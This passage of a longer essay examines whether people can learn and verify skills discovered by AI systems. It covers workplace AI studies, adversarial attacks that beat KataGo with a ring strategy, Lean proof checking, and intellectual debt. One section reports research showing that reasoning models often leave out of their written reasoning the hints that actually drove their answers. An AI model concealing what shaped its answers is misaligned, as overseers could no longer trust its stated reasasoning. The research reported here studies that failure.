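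Field studies suggest that the effect of advice also depends on who receives it, although these studies involve chatbots rather than self-taught systems. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a study of management consultants, cites research by Otis and colleagues on small-business owners in Kenya. Owners who were already doing well benefited from a chatbot's advice, while struggling owners tended to do worse when they followed it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that an assistant for customer-service agents at the Chinese company Alibaba shortened chats and raised customers' ratings, but disrupted the best agents' workflow. Customers were also no less likely to return with the same problem within three days.

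An employer who wants everyone to follow the machine's directions should first find out which workers can use them. It may also be possible to design the directions around the ways people usually depart from them, as Sun and colleagues did in work that Bastani and colleagues cite.

### Directions for work done by hand

The most obvious reason for people to do a job that a machine understands better is that the job is physical, and a program without a robot can't do it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether directions from a machine are enough for such work. Its aim was to find out whether chatbots help beginners acquire laboratory skills that someone could misuse.

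Researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The participants' only training was in safety and how to use a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the ordinary internet and 77 to use chatbots as well. The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks, which were growing cells, molecular cloning and producing a virus.

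Four people with chatbots (5.2%) and five in the internet group, who had no chatbots (6.6%), completed it. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a fairly large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the chatbot group's success rate to the internet group's runs from about 0.25 to 2.6.

Other measures were more favourable to the chatbots. In the chatbot group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others (p = 0.059). The chatbot group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned, and estimated that chatbots multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That gain would be useful if it is real, but it is far from enough to make a beginner competent.

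There seem to have been two problems. The first is that the chatbots often suggested incorrect genetic sequences and materials for molecular cloning, though newer models may well make fewer of these mistakes. The second is that written instructions don't convey how to do something with one's hands. People in both groups said that YouTube had helped them more than anything else, including any single chatbot. A better model could correct the sequences and still leave a beginner unsure how to handle the cells. Chick sexers similarly learned on live birds, with an expert checking the results.

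So physical work is the best reason to keep people in the job, but it is also where a machine's directions are likely to leave out the most. The trial doesn't test superhuman methods either, since the chatbots passed on what human biologists already knew. But if beginners struggle to follow directions for ordinary laboratory work, they are unlikely to find it easier to follow directions that no biologist understands.

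### Spreading what the best people already do

The best-known evidence of large gains in a real workplace comes from customer support. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 agents at a large software firm. The firm introduced an AI assistant gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't have it yet.

Agents resolved about 14% more problems per hour on average with the assistant, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026), a commentary from an American think tank, reports a 34% gain for new and less skilled agents and very little for the most experienced. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) adds that customers were in a better mood and fewer agents quit.

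Brookings explains that the assistant had picked up the tacit knowledge of the firm's most productive agents and passed it on to everyone else, so it didn't give agents a method better than the best human practice. Suppose that in a team of ten, one agent resolves four problems an hour and the others resolve three each, for a total of 31. If those nine learn enough from their colleague to resolve three and a half each, the total rises to 35.5, a gain of over 14%, even though nobody outperforms the best agent.

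The top agents gained little from the assistant, which fits a tool that had mostly learned from people like them. A system that was better than every agent should have had something to offer the best ones, just as professional Go players, and perhaps chess grandmasters, learned from programs that could beat them. This isn't proof, because the top agents might also have gained little from a superhuman assistant if they had found its advice disruptive.

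A software outage works like the delivery driver's test because it switches the assistant off without warning. Agents who keep their gains during an outage have probably learned something, but it would be what their best colleagues already knew. That would be encouraging for training in general, but it would be little evidence on whether a self-taught system could improve the whole firm beyond what its best agents can already do.

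### Why have people do the work at all?

Bastani and colleagues suggest that people may be preferable to algorithms in safety-critical work such as driving and healthcare, where algorithms may be less reliable. But if the machine is less reliable, its method probably does not beat the best human practice. For these jobs, Bastani and colleagues propose taking the tips from records of the best human workers, much as the customer-support assistant did.

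The other is sensitive work such as customer service, where people may want to deal with a person. The premises are more compatible here, because a machine could know the best thing to say to an angry customer who would still rather hear it from a person.

Law and liability are a better reason to teach a doctor than to tell her what to do. Suppose the law requires her to approve every treatment, and a program chooses treatments better than she does. The law gives her a reason to stay in the job, but presumably so that she will use her own judgement. If she approves whatever the program recommends without being able to assess it, patients lose most of the protection the rule was meant to give them.

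Cost is the simplest reason to teach workers instead of replacing them, and probably the least permanent. A phone that directs a driver costs much less than a driverless van, so giving the driver a better route may be profitable today. If driverless vans become cheap, it will no longer be profitable, and any training that hasn't earned back its cost by then will have lost money.

Economists have tried to work out more generally when a tool extends people's expertise and when it replaces it. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, distinguish skill at carrying out a task from judgement about what to do. In their simplest model, a worker keeps improving a piece of work, such as a product design. In each round she spots a further improvement with probability γ. If she spots one, she makes it and gains a net benefit *M*. If she doesn't, she stops. The expected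 value of the whole process is

$$V = \frac{\gamma M}{1-\gamma}$$

A worker who spots an improvement half the time makes one improvement on average, so *V* equals *M*. A worker with γ = 0.8 makes four. If a tool makes each improvement easier and raises *M* from 1 to 1.5 for both workers, *V* rises by 0.5 for the first and by 2 for the second. The tool takes over some of the skill of making improvements, and it makes the ability to spot them more valuable.

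Agrawal and colleagues infer that a tool may reduce inequality at first, because it makes up for a lack of skill at carrying out the work. As the tool improves, inequality may rise again, because people with good judgement get more out of it. The customer-support results fit the early stage. The model also gives a reason to keep people in work. Full automation requires someone to specify all the judgement in advance, so it may become less likely as tools improve and judgement becomes more valuable.

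This supports the third premise less than it appears to. In the model, people are worth employing for the judgement that the tool lacks. That is a reason to have them work alongside a self-taught system, but not to teach them the skill the system has already mastered. The simple model also assumes that the tool doesn't change γ, but a system that found the improvements by itself would replace some of the judgement too.

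Agrawal and colleagues say their framework builds on work by Autor and Thompson, who stress that the effect on workers depends on which parts of an occupation get automated. If an app handles a delivery driver's paperwork, she spends more of her day planning routes and driving, and her skill at planning matters more. If the app plans the routes, anyone with a licence can do the rest, and her years of experience are worth much less. Teaching her the app's method of planning would add to her expertise, but her employer has to want a driver who can plan, and an employer whose app never fails might not.

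### What mistakes do to the gain

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues' study of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group shows that a tool can raise output on most tasks and still do damage. The study used the version of GPT-4 available in April 2023. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) dates the first paper to September 2023 and the formal publication to March 2026.

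About half of the consultants worked on 18 tasks involved in developing and marketing a new shoe. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster, and graders rated their answers about 30% higher. The rest had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet they received looked complete, but notes from interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer. The researchers designed this task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if a consultant just pasted in the material.

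| Group | Correct recommendations | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes |
| GPT-4 and an introduction to using it well | 60% | 26 minutes |

On average, the consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those without it. An introduction to using GPT-4 didn't protect them and may have made them less accurate, though the difference between the GPT-4 groups with and without the introduction could be due to chance. Graders who didn't know the right answer also rated the recommendations made with GPT-4 as more coherent, even when the recommendations were wrong. A manager who judged these consultants by how well they argued would have concluded that the tool was helping.

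This was a single task designed to make one model fail, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen at work. A model from 2026 might well solve it. The more lasting problem is that the consultants couldn't easily tell which kind of task they were facing, even though both kinds were close to their normal work.

Dividing the average time by the share of correct answers gives 44 or 45 minutes per correct recommendation in all three groups. If a wrong recommendation only wasted the time spent on it, GPT-4 would have made almost no difference to the firm. The tool's value on this task therefore depends on how much further harm a wrong recommendation does.

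Suppose a worker who completes 100 tasks a day spends one day learning a machine's method and completes none that day. If she then completes 108 a day, the eight extra daily tasks make up for the 100 lost ones in 100 ÷ 8 = 12.5 working days.

Now suppose that the method has a hidden flaw. On one day in five, it spoils 5% of her 108 tasks. That is 5.4 tasks on a bad day, or 1.08 a day on average. Let *c* be the full cost of a spoiled task, measured in ordinary tasks and including the lost task itself. Her average daily gain is then

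$$8 - 1.08\,c$$

| Cost of a spoiled task, in ordinary tasks | Average daily gain | Days to repay the training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 14.5 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 21 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 38.5 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 227 |
| 8 | −0.6 | Never |

The gain disappears once a spoiled task loses as much value as about 7.4 ordinary tasks produce. If the task is delivering a parcel, a mistake probably means a second trip and an apology, and the method is worth learning. If the task is preparing a dose of medicine, one mistake could wipe out years of gains. Only extra mistakes count, though, since the old method must have spoiled some tasks too. If the machine's method prevented more mistakes than it added, the employer would benefit from the reduction as well.

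Training can also reduce output after the day in the classroom. Bastani and colleagues cite research showing that operations take about a third longer when surgeons first use a new device. If the worker's tasks took a third longer during her first week with the new method, she would complete only 75 a day and lose another 125 tasks over five days. Even without the hidden flaw, she would need about 28 normal days to make up the total loss. If recovery took longer than this, many workers would change jobs or methods first.

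An employer could skip the training and have an app direct the worker instead. The flaw would do the same damage unless she noticed on a bad day that something was wrong and stopped following the directions. The players who ignored the kitchen tip gave up a real gain by trusting their own judgement, but a worker who did the same would be right on one day in five.

Teaching the method to more people doesn't change the average loss per worker, but it does change when the losses occur. People who use their own methods tend to make different mistakes on different days. If a hundred workers have learned the same flawed method, and the bad day is the same for all of them, they will spoil 540 tasks that day. Their employer may have seen 800 extra tasks a day over the previous four days.

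## Checking a skill that nobody can explain

An employer whose hundred workers have just spoiled 540 tasks needed to find the flaw in their method before she taught it to them. She could not have found it by reading the reasoning behind the method, because nobody can write that reasoning down. The obvious alternative is to try the method many times and count the failures.

### Counting failures

Suppose the method fails in a share *p* of cases. If the trials are independent, the chance that *n* of them all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A high failure rate makes a clean record unlikely, so the tester can rule out any rate that would produce one less than 5% of the time. The highest rate she can't rule out satisfies

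$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the method fails at most about 1% of the time, because a method that failed more often would pass her test less than one time in twenty.

The rule works only if the trials are independent and resemble the cases in which people will use the method. The employer's flawed method spoils 5% of tasks on one day in five, or 1% on average, so it should pass 300 independent trials about one time in twenty. But if she tests 100 tasks a day for three days, the chance that all three are good days is 0.8³, or about 51%, so the method passes about half the time. Testing one task a day for 300 days would bring its chance of passing back to 5%, but few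 employers would wait that long.

Rare failures are hard to rule out even when the trials are independent. To show that a method gets fewer than one dose in a million wrong, a pharmacist needs three million trials without an error. If results come late, the program being tested may be out of date before the test ends. Suppose a program chooses hip implants, and a bad choice shows up after ten years. Following 300 patients for ten years would give a bound on the program's failure rate, but the hospital would probably have replaced the program by then. The hospital could instead use X-rays taken after one year, but this would only bound the rate of bad X-rays, which may not be a good guide to which implants last.

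Sometimes a skill can only be checked by asking for someone's opinion of the work, because there is no result to count. Three hundred approvals then put a bound on how often the judges disapprove, but the work may be wrong more often than that. Graders have rated wrong business recommendations as more coherent than right ones, and language models have given high marks to explanations that did not teach.

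### Searching for failures

Go has none of these difficulties. A game ends within hours, nobody disputes who won, and programs can play millions of games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) set out to beat KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo is free and learned by playing itself, and enthusiasts and professionals had been playing against it and studying with it since 2019. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited the weaknesses they found.

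A second program, the attacker, learned much as AlphaGo Zero had, with two changes. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself, and when it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones once it was winning.

The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then wrote a rule to stop KataGo passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. A tester who counted failures would then have concluded that the problem was solved.

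The researchers repeated the training against the patched program and got an attacker with a completely different strategy. The attacker gets KataGo to form a large group of stones in a ring, then captures all of it. The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans when its search makes 4,096 tries per move, but at that setting it lost 97% of 1,000 games to the attacker. With ten million tries per move, which take over an hour on good home equipment, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

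The attacker plays Go badly enough that amateurs can beat it. Yet for most of a typical game against it, KataGo put its own chance of winning above 99%, and it often lowered that estimate only one move before the attacker captured its ring of stones.

People could copy the strategy. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help. He won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other people have since used the strategy against several leading programs. The attacker is a self-taught system, so these players learned a machine's discovery and used it without the machine's help. The idea can be explained in a sentence, which probably made it easier to learn.

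### Attempts at repair

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the trap was already under way. The existing attacker's wins fell to 0 out of 50, which by the rule above puts its success rate at no more than about 6%. That bound applied only to that version of the attacker. After Wang and colleagues retrained it, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network.

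In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and tried two repairs that were more thorough. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they built a new Go program around a transformer, a different type of neural network.

| Version of KataGo | Tries per move | Attacker | Attacker's wins |
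|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4,096 | Original | 97% |
| May 2023, after practice on the trap | 32 | Original | 0 of 50 |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | Retrained | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | Retrained again | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | Retrained again | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | From the last round | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | Trained separately | 81% |

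The attacker in the last row needed less than 5% of the computing used for the defended program. The transformer also lost to the ring strategy. Tseng and colleagues also found a new weakness. One attacker beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games, at 512 tries per move, by getting it to give away two stones for no reason.

The attacks became harder to carry out, and Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more training of this kind would make them impractical. But most of the successful attackers still used some version of the ring. Each variation seems to have been a new problem for the program, whereas variations make little difference to a person who has seen the trap, and she can tell a beginner how to avoid it.

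According to the update log on KataGo's training site, its developers released their first transformer networks in July 2026, after these tests, and called them stronger than all earlier models. They began using them for practice games in August. The log lists no test against the ring strategy. Changing the network is unlikely to be enough by itself to stop that strategy, given what happened to the transformer that Tseng and colleagues built, though the new networks may also have benefited from years of practice on trap positions. Someone would have to train a new attacker against them to find out.

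Training an attacking program to search for failures can reveal a flaw that ordinary testing might never find. If the search finds nothing, there may still be flaws that a different attacker, or the same one with more training, could find. The method also needs a clear score, because the attacker is trained on whether each attempt succeeded. An attacker could learn to find delivery rounds that a route planner handles badly, since the hours a round takes are easy to measure, but it would be much harder to train one against a program that gives business advice.

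### What a pupil could inherit

A person who learns from a flawed program may learn the flaw too. Suppose a Go player reviews her games with a version of KataGo that has this weakness. In one game, her ring of stones is about to be captured, but the program gives her a 99% chance of winning. If she trusts it, she will learn that such positions are safe. Researchers who use the same program to grade her moves won't notice anything wrong, because the grades will contain the same mistake.

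This flaw probably does little harm to human players, because they learned to count the empty points around a group long before they had strong programs, and they can see that the ring is in danger. People who had learned a skill only from a machine would have no such independent knowledge to protect them. The further the skill was from anything people already know, the less existing knowledge they could check it against.

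### Comparing two systems

If people can't provide the comparison, another machine might be able to. In the 1980s, Michie and Hayes-Michie wanted to know whether Ken Thompson's table for the chess endgame of queen against two bishops was right. They wrote that the only known way to validate such a table was to check it against another built from scratch, so they decided to build one.

They had not done it by their final report in December 1988. Thompson's tables arrived on tapes that their computers couldn't read, and loading them took many months. Moving their chess software to new workstations took another five months of debugging, partly because the old and new computers stored the bytes of a number in different orders. They rebuilt a table for the smaller ending of queen against bishop to test their way of managing memory. The table they needed would have about 30 million entries for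 each side to move, after they used symmetry to remove duplicates. They hoped to compute it over the next year.

In principle, a program could check Thompson's table with less work by confirming that each entry agrees with the entries one move later. This would reveal damage to the tapes but would miss a mistake in the list of legal moves if the checking program used the same list. Michie and Hayes-Michie therefore had good reason to want a separate table.

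Independence matters because agreement is convincing only when the two systems make different mistakes. Suppose each is wrong in 1% of cases. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in only 1 case in 10,000. But if the second system also gets wrong 90% of the cases the first gets wrong, both will be wrong in 0.9% of cases, and the second system adds little as a check.

Go programs seem to be much closer to the second situation. Wang and colleagues trained their attacker only against KataGo, then tried it on two programs built by other teams. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but the attacker is weak enough to lose to amateurs. People using the ring strategy by hand did better, and *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website about the research, lists ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt, along with KataGo, as programs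 the strategy has beaten. Anyone who had checked KataGo's evaluation of a ring against one of these programs might well have got the same result.

The programs had different authors but similar training, which may explain the shared flaw. A contributor to the online discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* suggests that the networks learn a shortcut for judging whether a group of stones is safe. The network passes information from stone to stone about how many empty points the group touches. If the stones form a ring, this information could travel all the way round, and the network might count the same points twice. The contributor estimates that such a shortcut would work in over 99.9% of cases, so a network trained on ordinary practice games would be unlikely to learn anything better. Any program that learned from similar games could end up with the same shortcut.

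The contributor was only about 70% confident in this account, in which the type of network the programs shared was also partly to blame. The later transformer result counts against that part. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play itself is the cause. A program that only plays opponents with its own strengths and habits may never encounter positions that expose its mistakes.

KataGo's developers warn of a mild form of the problem on their training site. They rate new networks from over two million games played only against other KataGo networks, which may slightly inflate the ratings.

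A better comparison is with a system that works differently. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) tested KataGo on endgame puzzles for which another program can calculate the exact score and the best moves. Those answers don't come from self-play, so there is no reason to expect the same blind spots. Exact calculation is possible only because the board in these puzzles divides into separate areas that a program can analyse one at a time. Nobody has an exact solver for most of the game, and having one would reduce the need for KataGo.

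### Proofs that a machine can check

In mathematics, a machine can check an answer without being good at finding one. Lean is a programming language in which a person or a program can write out a theorem and every step of its proof. A fairly small part of Lean checks each step against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether anyone understands it. Unless the checker has an error, a proof that passes shows that the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms it uses.

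The formal statement may still differ from what its author intended. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Lean therefore accepts a proof that *n* − (*n* + 1) = 0 for every natural number *n*. The proof is valid, but someone who reads the minus sign in the ordinary way will believe something false.

A statement can also be trivially true because nothing meets its conditions. For example, every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes. When a research theorem has a page of conditions, it may be much harder to notice that no object could meet all of them. Someone who knows the subject still has to read the definitions and the statement, though these are usually far shorter than the proof.

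On 6 October 2026 OpenAI put this sort of checking to a very large test by publishing 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that they cover 372 groups of related results and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and said that some of the results without Lean proofs might contain errors.

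OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than 24 hours after posting them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* explains that a sign error had ruined an argument in one of them and affected the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, conditions or citations. A complete Lean proof would have exposed a sign error in an argument, because the next step would not have followed, but it would not necessarily have exposed a wrong statement.

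More than 3 of the 722 results may be wrong. People found those three errors in a day, and Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that checking everything could take years. According to Infobae, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious ones, among the proofs without Lean versions. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve as well. That would help people judge how often the model fails, which is hard to tell from a list of selected successes.

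Mathematicians disagree sharply about how valuable the release is. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that one result, related to the Riemann hypothesis, would earn a human "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Michael Douglas of Harvard University told reporters that a new era had begun. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, noticed that the manuscripts he looked at had better citations of other people's work than Bauerschmidt's description suggests.

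Many of the complaints are about intelligibility, which Lean doesn't test. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) describes a senior colleague of the writer who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it immediately. The writer also asked one of OpenAI's public models about the results and got the answer that at least one prominent result was "a serious hallucination". This is another comparison between two systems, and it isn't very useful, because the public model may have been right or may have been unable to follow the proof.

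### A proof that did not match its paper

An earlier result shows how a valid Lean proof can mislead people who want to understand the mathematics. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Mint reports that the model took about 88 hours to produce the solution and another 17 to write and check it in Lean.

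A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the Lean version with the paper and found that the two did not correspond, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version contains a solution, so the result is probably correct. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

This matters a great deal to someone who wants to learn from the result, though it may not matter much to someone who only wants to know whether it is true. Mathematicians had been working through the paper because they took the Lean proof as a sign that the paper's argument was sound. If Hansen's team is right, Lean had never checked the argument those mathematicians were studying.

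Checking is harder still when outsiders can't see the proof. In late October OpenAI said its model had settled part of another prize problem by showing that the mathematical framework of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe fundamental forces, is well founded. The same Hindustan Times article reports that the proof is 1,147 pages long and that a committee of five physicists wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it. OpenAI did publish the model's output for two other results it announced that day, so that experts could begin to work out what those results meant.

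Few other skills allow this kind of checking. Because the rules of chess are exact, a program can prove that a chess ending is won, but nobody can prove that a route will be fast in tomorrow's traffic or that a consultant has recommended the right brand. Even in mathematics, a proof that passes the check can leave people certain that a theorem is true without knowing why, which is an example of what the law professor Jonathan Zittrain calls intellectual debt.

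### Asking the machine for its reasons

AlphaGo Zero can't answer questions about its moves, but a language model can write out its reasoning before it gives an answer. If that text described everything that led to the answer, people could check it for mistakes.

Chen, Benton and colleagues tested this at the AI company Anthropic in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had almost certainly influenced it. The researchers then checked whether the written reasoning in these cases mentioned the hint, and usually it did not. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, mentioned it in 25% of cases, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 39%.

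They also trained models in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer and the training rewarded the model for choosing that answer. The models learned to follow the hint in over 99% of cases. In five of the six settings, they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Someone reading the reasoning would have seen an argument for a wrong answer and no sign that it came from a hint.

The models tested were from early 2025, and newer ones may disclose more or less of what influenced their answers. The researchers could check for omissions because they had planted the hints themselves. With a real question, nobody has a list of everything that might have influenced the answer. This kind of test can show that a model's stated reasons are incomplete, but a model that mentions every planted hint might still leave out something else.

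A machine's stated reason for an answer can be useful even if it played no part in producing that answer. Suppose a route planner tells a driver to go to the market after four because parking is easier then. She can check this by going at different times. If it's true, she has learned something, whether or not the planner took parking into account. But she shouldn't use the reason to predict when the planner will go wrong. If the planner chose the time because of a pattern in last year's traffic, a new road could make its advice bad even if parking after four was still just as easy.

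One way to make reasons more trustworthy is to tie them to claims a program can check. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) does this for Go, using about 10,000 games that strong players had reviewed for weaker ones. The reviewers used ordinary language to explain their opinions on matters such as the shape of a group or the balance of territory. For each position, KataGo gives the chance of winning, the expected lead in points, the best continuations and an estimate of who will own each part of the board.

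A comment that contradicts all of these figures is probably wrong, while one that agrees with them may be true without being the reason for the move. The check can also fail when KataGo itself is wrong. If a reviewer correctly warned that a ring of stones was about to die, a version of KataGo with the old weakness could mark the warning as a mistake.

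## The argument that unexplained knowledge builds up a debt

Someone who accepts a theorem because Lean has checked the proof, or a program's advice because it passed 300 trials, has an answer without knowing why it is right. Zittrain (2022), in *Intellectual Debt*, compares such answers to borrowed money, because people can use them at once and put off understanding them. He had made the argument in an earlier essay, a version of which appeared in *The New Yorker* in July 2019.

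One of his examples is aspirin, which chemists discovered in 1897 and which nobody fully explained until 1995. (Part of the explanation came sooner. In 1971 John Vane showed that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and swelling.) Zittrain doesn't think people should have waited. He says that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked. He worries because machine learning now produces answers of this kind in a great many fields at once. His argument has four steps:

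1. People who have an answer but no theory behind it can't tell in advance when the answer will stop holding.
2. When unexplained systems feed one another, they fail in ways that nobody foresees.
3. Once answers are cheap, few people look for the reasons behind them.
4. So a society can gain answers and lose the knowledge it would need to correct them.

The conclusion is only that this can happen, which is hard to deny. How much anyone should worry depends on how often the first three steps are true.

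### When an answer stops holding

Zittrain's evidence for the first step comes from programs that recognise images. MIT students changed a photograph of a cat so slightly that people saw no difference, and Google's program classified it as guacamole with complete confidence. They also painted a plastic turtle that the program classified as a rifle from every angle. Zittrain thinks that a system with a theory of whiskers and ears would be harder to fool, or at least fail in ways people could anticipate. KataGo's failure to recognise rings of stones is similar.

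In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London took the opposite view of medicine, arguing that doctors are right to put evidence that a treatment works above knowledge of how it works, because medical theories have such a poor record. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return, but trials eventually showed that this was false. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease, but researchers stopped one trial of beta-carotene early because the people taking it were getting more lung cancer and dying sooner. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although their developers usually have some theory of why they should work.

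London borrows an example from Aristotle. One person knows from experience that chicken is good for the sick. Another knows that lean meat is good for them, but not that chicken is lean. The first person is more useful to a patient. London therefore calls a general preference for simpler, less accurate programs "a lethal prejudice".

This is a good reply, but Zittrain compares answers that have no theory behind them with answers backed by a good theory, while London compares them with answers backed by a bad one. Structural engineers have a good theory, so they can work out what load a bridge will bear before anyone builds it, and London accepts that explanations deserve more weight in their field. In much of medicine the choice is between a tested answer and a plausible guess, and the tested answer is safer.

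Testing can still fail to show when an answer will stop being true. London discusses a program, studied by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than average. This matched the records, because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. But if a hospital had used the program to decide who needed intensive care, it might have denied these patients that care, making the prediction false.

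London concludes that a program should do only the tasks on which people have tested it, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. That rule would have protected the asthma patients if somebody had noticed that predicting deaths under normal care is a different task from deciding who needs care, though the two look very alike. More tests on old records would not have helped, because those patients had all received the usual care. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate program that they could read and adjust, and a doctor who reads that asthma lowers the risk of death will probably ask why. London also wants trials in which doctors use a program on new patients. Such a trial should reveal the mistake too, though some patients might be harmed first.

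### Systems that feed one another

In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen looked into an ordinary used book about fly genetics that was on sale at Amazon for over $1.7 million. He found that one seller set its price at 99.83% of a competitor's, and that the competitor set its own at 127.059% of the first seller's. Each round of adjustments therefore multiplied the prices by

$$0.9983 \times 1.27059 \approx 1.268$$

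At that rate, a $50 book passes $1.7 million after 44 rounds.

Zittrain uses this case to show what can happen when automatic systems respond to one another, but it is better evidence that unexplained systems are hard to repair than that they are more likely to fail. Each pricing rule takes one sentence to state, and each seller presumably knew its own. The failure happened because nobody had considered the two rules together, so explaining each one would not have prevented it. Because the rules were simple, Eisen could work them out afterwards from a few days' prices. If two neural networks had been setting the prices, he might have learned only that the prices were absurd.

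Zittrain also compares these systems to drugs, where the number of tests needed to find harmful interactions grows exponentially. This is true if combinations of every size matter. Twenty drugs make only 190 pairs, but the number of combinations of two or more is

$$2^{20} - 20 - 1 = 1{,}048{,}555$$

Researchers cannot run a million trials to test every combination of drugs. A theory helps by suggesting which combinations are dangerous, so that researchers can test those first. London's case for trials is weaker here because a trial usually tests one treatment at a time. According to Zittrain, people mostly discover drug interactions after the drugs are on the market and patients start to suffer.

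### Who still looks for the reasons

Zittrain expects companies to be satisfied with answers that work, even without an explanation. Companies also own much of the data, so academics who want to explain the answers may never see it, and public funding may shift toward finding answers too. He quotes a protein-folding researcher who complained that his field gave large data sets more prestige than new ideas. That is one scientist's impression, and Zittrain gives no figures showing that the search for explanations is declining.

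A better theory can at first make worse predictions than the one it will replace. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Terence Tao* gives the example of Copernicus, whose model had the planets moving in circles around the sun. If astronomers of his time had owned a program that predicted the planets' positions very accurately, a patron who cared only about predictions would have had no reason to pay for work on Copernicus's model, and Kepler might have had no such model to improve.

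A case from mathematics counts against this argument, because an unexplained answer led an expert to look for an explanation. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's model Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when a map built from polynomials can be reversed. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* reports that Terence Tao of UCLA, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, then tried to make sense of the disproof so that it would seem less miraculous. He thought it highly unlikely that the model had found its counterexample by brute force.

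But the Jacobian conjecture was famous. Few people will ever study why a route planner puts the bakery before the school, and most unexplained answers will be more like that. Zittrain is probably right about these ordinary answers, though many of them don't matter much, and he says that nobody needs a theory of why peanut butter and banana go well on a pizza.

He proposes a kind of balance sheet that records where people rely on answers they can't explain. Companies would deposit their data and programs where academics could study them, and researchers could start with the debts that looked most dangerous. The proposal has the advantage of not requiring anyone to explain everything, but it would depend on companies opening up systems they now keep secret.

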